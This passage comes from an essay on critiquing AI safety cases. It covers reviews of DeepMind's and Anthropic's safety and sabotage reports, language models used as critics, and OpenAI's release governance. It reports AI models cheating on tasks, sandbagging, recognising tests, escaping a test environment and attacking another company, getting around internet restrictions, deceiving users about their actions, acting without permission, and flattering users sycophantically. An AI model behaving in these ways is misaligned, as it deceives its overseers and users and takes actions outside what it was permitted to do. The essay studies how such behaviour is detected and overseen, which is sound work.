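The reviewers tested the premise about human oversight by looking for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the usual controls failed to stop a change made through a privileged channel, even though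 no skilled deception was involved.

The CrowdStrike case alone refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it, because one counter-example disproves a claim that something cannot happen. Knight Capital is a weaker example, since its losses were less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

DeepMind could fairly reply that it was concerned with deliberate sabotage, and that both counter-examples were accidents, which don't show that a saboteur could do equal damage without hiding anything. But the company would then have to narrow its claim to deliberate harm and find evidence for that. This would be a useful result even if the counter-examples don't settle the argument.

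### Three counter-cases

A counter-case is normally an argument that a system is not safe enough. The three in this review supported a weaker claim, that DeepMind had not shown its system to be safe.

DeepMind had eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine of them measured much the same thing, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five tests of covert ability gave DeepMind's claim meaningful support. DeepMind also had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

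Another counter-case was that the safety case relied on human oversight without specifying who would review the model's work, what authority they would have or how quickly they could step in. The last was that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it, such as how it controls updates and whether its safety staff are competent.

Some of these arguments would defeat almost any safety case for an AI model. The reviewers argued that tests of an opaque system's behaviour cannot alone demonstrate failure rates of around one in a billion, which they described as typical for systems that can do severe harm. They acknowledged that the gaps reflect the state of the field. This objection may be correct, but careful and careless developers would both fail it, so it doesn't help a board tell a good safety case from a bad one. The finding that nine tests overlap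 is more useful because DeepMind could replace those tests.

### What the later analysis added

The reviewers kept their notes from the first reading, so they could see how much the later work had contributed. Their combined notes already included many of the problems they later described in detail. They also saw from the start that the safety case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety work noticed more.

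On first reading, the reviewers raised four points that the structured work did not develop. They said that DeepMind had asked whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to, and that the argument treated this ability as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part. They also doubted that the argument worked if monitoring was ineffective, and could not tell whether it rested on the model's inability to scheme or on human control.

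This suggests that an organisation with little time should start by asking several experienced people to read the safety case separately. The reviewers say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. However, they had studied safety case methods the week before the first reading, so that reading was not a test of reviewing without a method. Some findings, such as the mismatch between the argument and its citations, also clearly needed more than a quick read.

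The formal weighing of evidence helped least. Two members applied the comparison behind the likelihood ratio to DeepMind's test results. They found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its results were "not directly useful". They did not publish numerical estimates, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. A more precise calculation also could not have resolved the main dispute, which was about whether the tests resembled real use.

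They used verbal categories instead, rating the results as "moderate" support for the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

DeepMind had already openly noted ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list. It still expected its case to hold for the near future, but it had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable. For those ten defeaters, the reviewers mainly added a demand that DeepMind answer them.

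### METR's questions to Anthropic

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes against its developers' intentions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, which could ask Anthropic for answers directly, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low but disputed parts of the reasoning.

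METR saw an unredacted draft and an internal review by another Anthropic team. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on. One assumption concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Monitors rely on this text to notice bad intentions, but it becomes less trustworthy if training has rewarded the model for making it look acceptable. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

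METR identified a fact that Anthropic's argument relied on and asked how the company knew it. It could do this without knowing the answer or arguing that Anthropic was wrong. The devil's advocates in Waddell's murder-mystery groups had a similar job. When only the developer has the information, asking such questions may be the most efficient thing an outsider can do.

METR graded its objections as minor if they were very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant if they introduced real uncertainty about a claim, and critical if they were likely to affect the conclusion. An earlier version of the review contained 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version contained nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic had resolved more issues than the difference between the totals.

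In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two major objections to the evidence. One was that the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour less informative. METR had raised this as a significant issue in 2025, and the new report had not resolved it to METR's satisfaction. The other was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could *not* do.

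METR's own tests also gave it a reason to doubt Anthropic's assessment. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous version. The comparison is rough because METR's equipment and checks differed between the two.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from the review. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommends the review of the original. This is good practice because a reader who sees only the corrected report cannot tell how many problems the company had missed.

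METR removed or downgraded other issues after private correspondence, and the public mostly cannot check its reasons. Anthropic also told METR privately that one experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

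### The survey of 16 employees

METR's clearest example of one-sided handling of evidence concerns a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic wanted to show that Opus 4.6 could not take over the company's research, because a model that could might speed up AI development dangerously. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on the survey, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better supporting tools. According to the sabotage report, none of the 16 thought it could.

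At first, however, three employees thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, and afterwards counted all five as negative. It did not ask the employees who had given the reassuring answer to clarify theirs.

Checking surprising answers is reasonable, and some of the five may well have misunderstood the question. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these employees strongly. But following up only the unwelcome answers can move the total in only one direction. The bias is easier to see with the result reversed. If 11 employees had called the model dangerous and Anthropic had contacted only those 11, the follow-up would clearly have tilted the result towards safety. Contacting all 16, or a random selection, would have been fairer.

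METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found further faults in the survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. The form also described the abilities in question as ones "that we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged employees to agree.

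One of the five had never directly answered no. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review of the research section. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer the question. METR, though well informed, had missed the error in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

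METR also questioned whether the survey supported the conclusion. A model that carried out every experiment while people chose the direction of research could speed up AI development enormously without completely replacing anyone. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been public for months without credible reports that it had automated an important field of research.

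That last reason resembles the argument from the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, but it is stronger here because thousands of people would have had an incentive to show that the model could automate research, and success would be hard to miss. The same months without incident are much weaker evidence that the model would not cause a rare catastrophe.

### Access and independence

The team with the least access to confidential information was also the freest to publish.

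| Review | Confidential access | Company's power over publication | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind safety case | Very little contact | Could comment on a draft | Important gaps; weak support for key claims |
| Anthropic's 2025 pilot report | Unredacted report, internal review, checklist answers | Checked the review under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing | Risk low; some reasoning overconfident |
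| Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor issue | Risk very low but not negligible; several claims weak |
| Anthropic's section on automated research | Confidential supplement and survey questions | Could redact or veto; no redactions | Risk very low; evidence inadequate |

A company's veto over publication can matter even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften a criticism to make sure it appears. Readers also cannot count the reviews that a company has suppressed. But Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was carrying out the 2026 reviews, so people would have noticed if one had not appeared. METR wants future agreements to cover only the removal of sensitive information.

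Reviewers who can read confidential statements may still be unable to verify them. In 2025 METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. METR also wanted to compare the company's checklist answers with what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That interview could have exposed a false answer, but the employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, which provides little reassurance when it comes from one person.

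The DeepMind reviewers recommend that developers let trusted outsiders run tests themselves and inspect records of what the model did. If a company must keep evidence secret, it should say that the evidence exists and how the argument uses it. They also suggest naming the organisation as the author of a safety case, because people find it easier to criticise a company's document than a colleague's.

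A company also decides how often to seek outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside review of its risk reports. The trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) also notes this and urges the trust to request a review next time.

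### No second team

All these reviews examined models that people were already using, so they could not affect the original decision to release them. The reviews led Anthropic to correct and clarify its reports, but the published record does not show that any of them stopped or delayed a release.

How much the reviewers' methods contributed is also uncertain. No comparison group read the same documents for the same amount of time without a special method. Six experienced people might have found just as much in four person-months of ordinary reading. The DeepMind reviewers judged the usefulness of their own work, and Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the paper, helped to devise Assurance 2.0. Nobody has a complete list of the real flaws, so nobody can say what share the reviewers found or how many of their objections were mistaken.

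A second team would help with part of this. If two teams work separately and each finds 20 genuine flaws, ten of them the same, then each team has found half of the other's. If that is also their success rate for flaws in general, the total is about 40:

estimated total = (20 × 20) / 10 = 40

Together the teams have found 30 different flaws, so about ten remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to notice the obvious flaws and miss the obscure ones. The estimate is valid only if neither team reads the other's findings first and someone checks that the flaws are real. DeepMind's own list of objections cannot serve as the second set, because the reviewers had read it.

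## Language models as critics in a review

A second team of reviewers would have needed another four person-months to examine DeepMind's safety case. A language model can go through the same document in minutes. Researchers have tried using language models to play devil's advocate in group discussions, to generate defeaters, and to replace a panel of experts. Most of these experiments used models much weaker than those available in late 2026, so the objections may now be better than the results suggest. The findings about how people react to a machine's objections are less likely to be out of date.

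### Devil's advocates in group discussions

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 350 people in 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each of eight defendants, group members made their own predictions, saw a prediction program's recommendation, discussed the case and voted. The experimenters had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous offences out of the program's training data. The program was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment, compared with 62.5% of the others.

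In most groups, the language model GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate. It argued against either the program's recommendation or the majority's opinion, and it either asked questions only at the start or kept replying throughout. Of these four versions, only the one that argued against the recommendation and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate. The gain was equivalent to about six or seven percentage points on a single case.

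This is weak evidence because the result only just reached significance (p = 0.047), and if none of the four versions worked, there would still be about a 19% chance that at least one would appear to (1 − 0.95⁴, treating the comparisons as independent). No version significantly reduced how often groups followed the recommendation when it was wrong, which is the mistake a safety panel most needs to avoid. Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, so a panel's rating of its own performance is a poor way to judge such a critic.

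*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. In the study, 138 groups of three did a hidden-profile task, in which members had to pool their facts to find the best of three job candidates. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. It was not given the facts about the candidates or told which one was best.

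| Help from the language model | Groups in which all three members chose the best candidate | Private facts mentioned about that candidate, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (33%) | 1.7 |
| Separate messages to each member | 26 of 46 (57%) | 1.9 |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (57%) | 2.3 |

The experiment doesn't show how much the devil's advocacy contributed, because groups received it together with the summaries and prompts. A group counted as successful only if all three members chose the best candidate. Groups with the language model were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from winning over the last person to disagree. In a safety review, that person may be the one who is right. However, groups that received messages together mentioned significantly more private facts about the best candidate than groups without help, which suggests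 they also had a better discussion.

The members of each group in this experiment started with different views, since each member's facts favoured a different candidate. A panel whose members all want to release M would be harder to help. Córdova and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a language model led groups to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions.

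### Whether a machine makes it safer to disagree

A language model could take over the unpleasant part of devil's advocacy. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Their instructions led the seniors and the junior to prefer different options. The junior believed the seniors' evaluation would affect her pay.

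Every group held one discussion without a language model and one with it. In half the groups, the model posted its own counterarguments every eight turns. In the other half, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know the juniors could do this. Juniors then rated the experience from 1 to 7.

| Juniors' average rating | No language model | Its own counterarguments | Counterarguments and the junior's reworded messages |
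|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the model gave its own counterarguments, juniors felt less alone and more satisfied, but they did not feel safer. One junior in an earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, also reported feeling less isolated. Lee and colleagues had expected the private channel to protect juniors best, but it made them feel worse. Several saw seniors dismiss their ideas because the ideas seemed to come from an AI. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

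Only 12 juniors experienced each version of the model, so the averages are imprecise. Lee and colleagues also did not measure accuracy, and groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. Still, the results are a reason not to pass a junior tester's doubts about M through a chatbot. The panel might not learn that somebody who had worked with M believed the objection, which is the most important fact about it.

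### Model-generated defeaters

In the NASA presentation *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) asked whether any science supported the enthusiasm for using language models in safety certification. The published tests of using language models to find defeaters are few and small.

*CoDefeater* (Gohar et al., 2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked for every reason to doubt it. The claims came from two safety cases, one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider and one for a small drone's battery. Experts had already written 123 such reasons, called defeaters, for these claims. The model's answers fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17.

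The missed defeaters were often challenges to an assumption behind the claim. For example, one claim was that the collider's protection would act only if it lost a particular 10 MHz signal. An expert had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model's answers were based on the assumption that it was. The same kind of mistake in M's safety case would be to suggest many ways M might fail a test task without asking whether single questions were the right tasks.

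The model also suggested five problems with the drone that the experts had missed, including attacks by birds. Gohar and Lutz judged these plausible from their own knowledge of drones. They also noticed redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as budget constraints, but did not count them. Their experiment therefore measured the share of the experts' objections that the model reproduced, but not how many of the model's own objections were good. No later test appears to give a full count of useful, duplicate and wrong objections.

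Useful objections are hard to count. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed 171 model-generated defeaters for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*. Two safety experts had scored how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why, giving 0 for a missing or unusable explanation, 1 for a generic one and 2 for a specific and reasonable one.

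For the cruise control, one expert gave the "why" full marks in 55 of 75 defeaters and the other in 50. They seem to agree that about two-thirds were good, but they often disagreed about which ones. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

Here pₒ is the share of defeaters that both experts marked the same way, and pₑ is the share expected if they had marked at random. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement. The experts agreed no more often than expected by chance on this part, and their highest kappa on any part was 0.44. A developer who reports that two-thirds of a model's objections were useful may therefore be reporting only one reviewer's opinion.

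Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to do the marking, using the defeaters the experts agreed on. This could make marks more consistent, but because the software learns from the same experts, its marks can't be used to check whether they were right. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon's warning that a general search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis, because many of the "defeaters" are ways for the system to fail rather than flaws in the argument.

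Checking objections can take far more time than generating them. Suppose a language model writes 300 objections to M's safety case, 15 of them are sound, and an engineer needs 20 minutes to assess each one (invented figures). The engineer spends 100 hours, or nearly seven hours for every sound objection. That could still be worthwhile if one of the 15 identifies a flaw that would have led to a disaster. But a developer could also use the 285 unsound objections to make the safety case look thoroughly tested. Gohar and colleagues warn of such "confidence-inflating" objections and want a written justification whenever someone dismisses one.

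People may also learn less when a model writes the objections for them. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) suggests that the struggle to produce a safety case may be part of what makes it good. The volunteers whose calibration improved in Koriat's experiments had written their own contrary reasons, and nobody appears to have tested whether reading a model's reasons works as well. It would be safer for reviewers to write their own objections before consulting the model.

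### A simulated panel of experts

In the Delphi method, experts make estimates anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity lets people change their minds without embarrassment and stops the most senior person from dominating. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with a language model because they needed probabilities for their defeaters and wanted a method others could repeat.

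One study ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini and assigned each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability. If the standard deviation of the estimates was below 10 percentage points, the process stopped. Otherwise, every copy received the previous answers and tried again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose estimates had changed least between rounds.

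Barrett and colleagues first tried the method on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all about events after the model's training data ended. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, even though they could use more recent information. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities, which can improve calibration without improving the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

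The panel then estimated how likely each of eight objections to the cyber safety case was to hold up. It gave seven of them a probability between 62% and 73%. These included the objections that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that evaluators under pressure may bias the test tasks. When the researchers ran the whole process ten times, the answers typically varied by only 4 to 7 points.

This consistency shows that the method is repeatable, not that it is accurate. Success on the Metaculus questions, which had definite answers, is limited evidence that the method works on objections like "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring", because nobody can say exactly what would settle them. The weighting is also questionable, because a copy that ignores good arguments will change its estimate least.

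A bigger problem is that the 50 experts were all the same model. Averaging cancels errors only if they differ. If every expert's error is equally large and any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging n experts leaves this fraction of the typical error of one expert:

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the estimates of 50 independent experts reduces the typical error to 14% of a single expert's. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the typical error of the average is still 90% of a single expert's, so the other 49 experts add very little. Assigning one copy of a language model the role of an economist may vary its wording without giving it different knowledge.

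Agreement within such a panel can also be misleading. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that simulated groups converged more than the human groups they were meant to reproduce. The size of its main result depends on restricting the analysis to 45 groups, a choice the researchers made after seeing the data. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining language models with human experts, which would at least introduce some different kinds of error.

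*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that people also make better use of the arguments than weaker models do. In one of its setups, people deliberated with two language models, each assigned to argue for a different statement. A safety panel could copy this by having one model attack M's safety case and another defend it, while people decide.

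### Whether a model's objection counts as dissent

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) argues for giving the dissenting role to a machine, partly because people struggle to argue for points they do not believe. Chiang and colleagues suggest that a language model can present "genuine opposing viewpoints". But a model instructed to object is as much an assigned critic as a human devil's advocate. It also takes no risk by speaking, so it cannot show the courage that Nemeth thinks makes sincere dissent effective. If panel members respond to the model as people did to her role-players, they may strengthen their original case instead of reconsidering it. No experiment seems to have compared how panels respond to the same objection from a sincere colleague, an assigned colleague and a machine.

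A language model can provide something closer to a real opinion if the developer asks it for a verdict instead of an attack. The developer can then measure how informative its verdicts are. Suppose the model objects to 20 of 100 sound safety cases and 60 of 100 with a known flaw. It is then three times as likely to object to a flawed case as to a sound one. A human reviewer would need years to assess that many cases.

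The best argument for using language models as critics is that they can read every revision of a safety case at little cost, and they don't become less thorough because their last ten objections led nowhere. Most groups have no trained facilitator or critic, as Córdova and colleagues point out, so even a mediocre model may be better than having no trained critic.

### Blind spots that the critic and the system share

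The model under review and the model criticising it could have the same gaps, since they may come from the same company or have learned from much of the same text. If the developer used a language model to write the test tasks and it wrote only single questions, the same model may not object, as a critic, that the tasks should have been long projects.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model misses more flaws in a safety case when the case is for a closely related model. The simulated panel's ratings are one reason to test this. The panel, made up of 50 copies of a language model, rated seven of the eight objections as likely to hold up but gave only 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme and bypass fine-tuning, the further training meant to shape their behaviour. The low figure may have been reasonable, or the copies may have underrated a risk posed by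 models like themselves.

Shared gaps matter most when the critic finds nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that M's safety case has a serious flaw, and the critic never raises a false alarm. If the critic would find 70% of such flaws, finding none should lower the chance of a flaw to about 7% (0.06/0.86). But if the developer has already used the same model to find and remove flaws, the critic might catch only 10% of those that remain. Finding none would then lower the chance only to about 18% (0.18/0.98), and a panel that assumed a 70% detection rate would greatly underestimate the risk.

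Using a critic model from another company should help, though it may share some blind spots because companies train their models on overlapping data. The developer can measure how many they share by planting known flaws in old safety cases and comparing which ones each model and each human reviewer misses. M is a particularly poor critic of the claim that it behaves in use as it did under test, because if it were hiding its real behaviour, it could also hide the flaw in that claim.

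## Using the techniques before an AI release

Finding a serious flaw in a safety case may change nothing if the people who decide on the release never hear of it or feel free to ignore it. The techniques therefore need to be part of the company's procedure, early enough for an objection to cause a delay. OpenAI rewrote much of its procedure in 2026 and now asks for a written dissent before some training runs. It has also published or explained two decisions, one to release a model update that it soon withdrew and one to hold a model back.

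### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles the gravest risks. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. DeepMind's outside reviewers had no such definition. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but it still called the older one the foundation. The newer framework's processes apply to models that the company has released, and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

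In July 2026, OpenAI models still in testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the following month the company admitted its safety rules were outdated and said it was rewriting them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI wants the documents to eventually become full safety cases, a goal it calls an "aspirational north star".

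*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's guidelines include a written dissent in the safety review. Once the safety case is ready, someone who did not write it drafts the dissent, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the training run. OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them.

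OpenAI's heading for this step is "Dissents (pre-mortems)", according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The step as described is closer to devil's advocacy or a short counter-case. Klein's pre-mortem involves the whole team, so people in different jobs can each contribute knowledge that a single dissenter wouldn't have in full. An organisation that counts a dissent as its pre-mortem has used only one of the two techniques.

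The guidelines also don't cover the decision to release a model. They apply only to reinforcement learning, and not to the use of a model inside the company or by the public, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outsiders. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether every release gets that scrutiny.

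thezvi would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, because the three leaders whom OpenAI names all sit near the same level of management. His point has some force even if all three are conscientious. People who share the same deadlines and read the same documents are likely to miss the same things.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety policies too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such policies, which cover how the companies test for severe risks, what safeguards they apply and how they hold themselves accountable. A company can hold itself accountable in many ways without giving anyone the job of arguing against a release.

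Most of what outsiders know about how Anthropic's safety judgments are challenged concerns the internal and outside reviews of its risk reports. These reviews are evidence that Anthropic invites criticism, but they don't establish that it requires criticism before releasing a model, since the models in those reports were already in use when METR's reviews appeared.

Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is little help in working out who makes the deployment decision, because the six outside reviewers could not establish whether it had informed that decision. Reviewers who don't know which decision a document informs also can't tell when an objection would be too late.

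### The sycophantic update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began withdrawing the update on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

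OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. But some of the experienced staff who try each model before launch reported that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the fault, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

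OpenAI mistakenly counted the A/B test as evidence against the testers' worry. People tend to like being agreed with, so a sycophantic update would probably do well in such a test.

Suppose, using invented figures, that users would like a good update 80% of the time and a sycophantic one 90% of the time, while testers would find a good update slightly off 20% of the time and a sycophantic one 60% of the time. If users like the update and testers find it slightly off, the chance that it is sycophantic rises from 10% before testing to about 27%. The users' approval adds slightly to that rise, so it does not offset the testers' unease.

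The A/B test was also less independent of training than it looked. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward during training, and suspects that this helped make the model more agreeable. The A/B test then measured the same kind of ratings, so the model passed a test of something it had been trained to do.

Someone applying consider-the-opposite could have asked how a harmful update would score on this test. The question seems obvious in hindsight, which is a reason for caution. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt uneasy about half of those updates, their unease was weak evidence, and acting on it every time would have blocked half of the harmless updates.

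OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, based on "qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. The promise matters because an ordinary update like this one falls far below the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold of severe harm. The safety tests that could block a launch in 2025 dealt mostly with malicious users, but this model was harming people who had asked it for help.

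### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It did not always tell users accurately what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

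The model had also improved in that it gave up less readily on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Persistence is useful, but a persistent model may also take actions that nobody has authorised. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a benefit that users would have noticed at once against faults that might have gone unnoticed for some time.

Perhaps the company was applying the lesson of 2025 when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but that model's measurements were bad. The sycophantic update had favourable measurements, and only the testers' impressions were unfavourable. This is the difference that matters most for the 2025 promise. The company has shown that it will hold back a model that fails its tests, but it is still unknown whether it would hold one back because experienced people felt uneasy about good results.

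Delay was also unusually easy to accept. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a strong model. OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny and had paused training of its most capable models only days before, after a different model got around its internet restrictions. Nothing published suggests that a pre-mortem or a written dissent contributed to the delay.

### Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

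In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the agreements in detail.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
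|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on models used only internally |
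| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of the terms protect the evaluators' independence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

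Still, thezvi argues that this falls well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat and are limited in whom they may talk to. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalls outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more.

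The missing task is a serious gap for a release decision, because an evaluator might establish that monitoring misses one attack in five without learning whether the people who approved the release knew. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a follow-up study of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform release decisions. That study would come closest to filling the gap.

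### A timetable for model M

The developer of M wants to release it in ten weeks. The following timetable orders the techniques so that each one builds on the results of the previous one.

| Weeks before planned release | Step | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reviewers and other staff write private estimates | A probability and a contrary reason for each claim |
| 9 | The team holds a pre-mortem | The imagined causes of failure |
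| 9 to 3 | Owners investigate the objections | The test, the result that would confirm the objection, and the outcome |
| 8 to 2 | Someone who disagrees writes a counter-case | An argument that M is not safe enough, with a separate estimate of the risk |
| 1 | The decision-maker replies in writing | An answer to each open objection, and the decision |

No experiment has tested the sequence as a whole. The support for its parts varies a good deal, and in places it is thin.

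### Private estimates before any discussion

Each reviewer reads the evidence for M's seven claims with the developer's percentages removed. For each claim, she writes down one serious reason it might be false, then her probability that it is true. The other staff the company polls do the same for the claims they know about.

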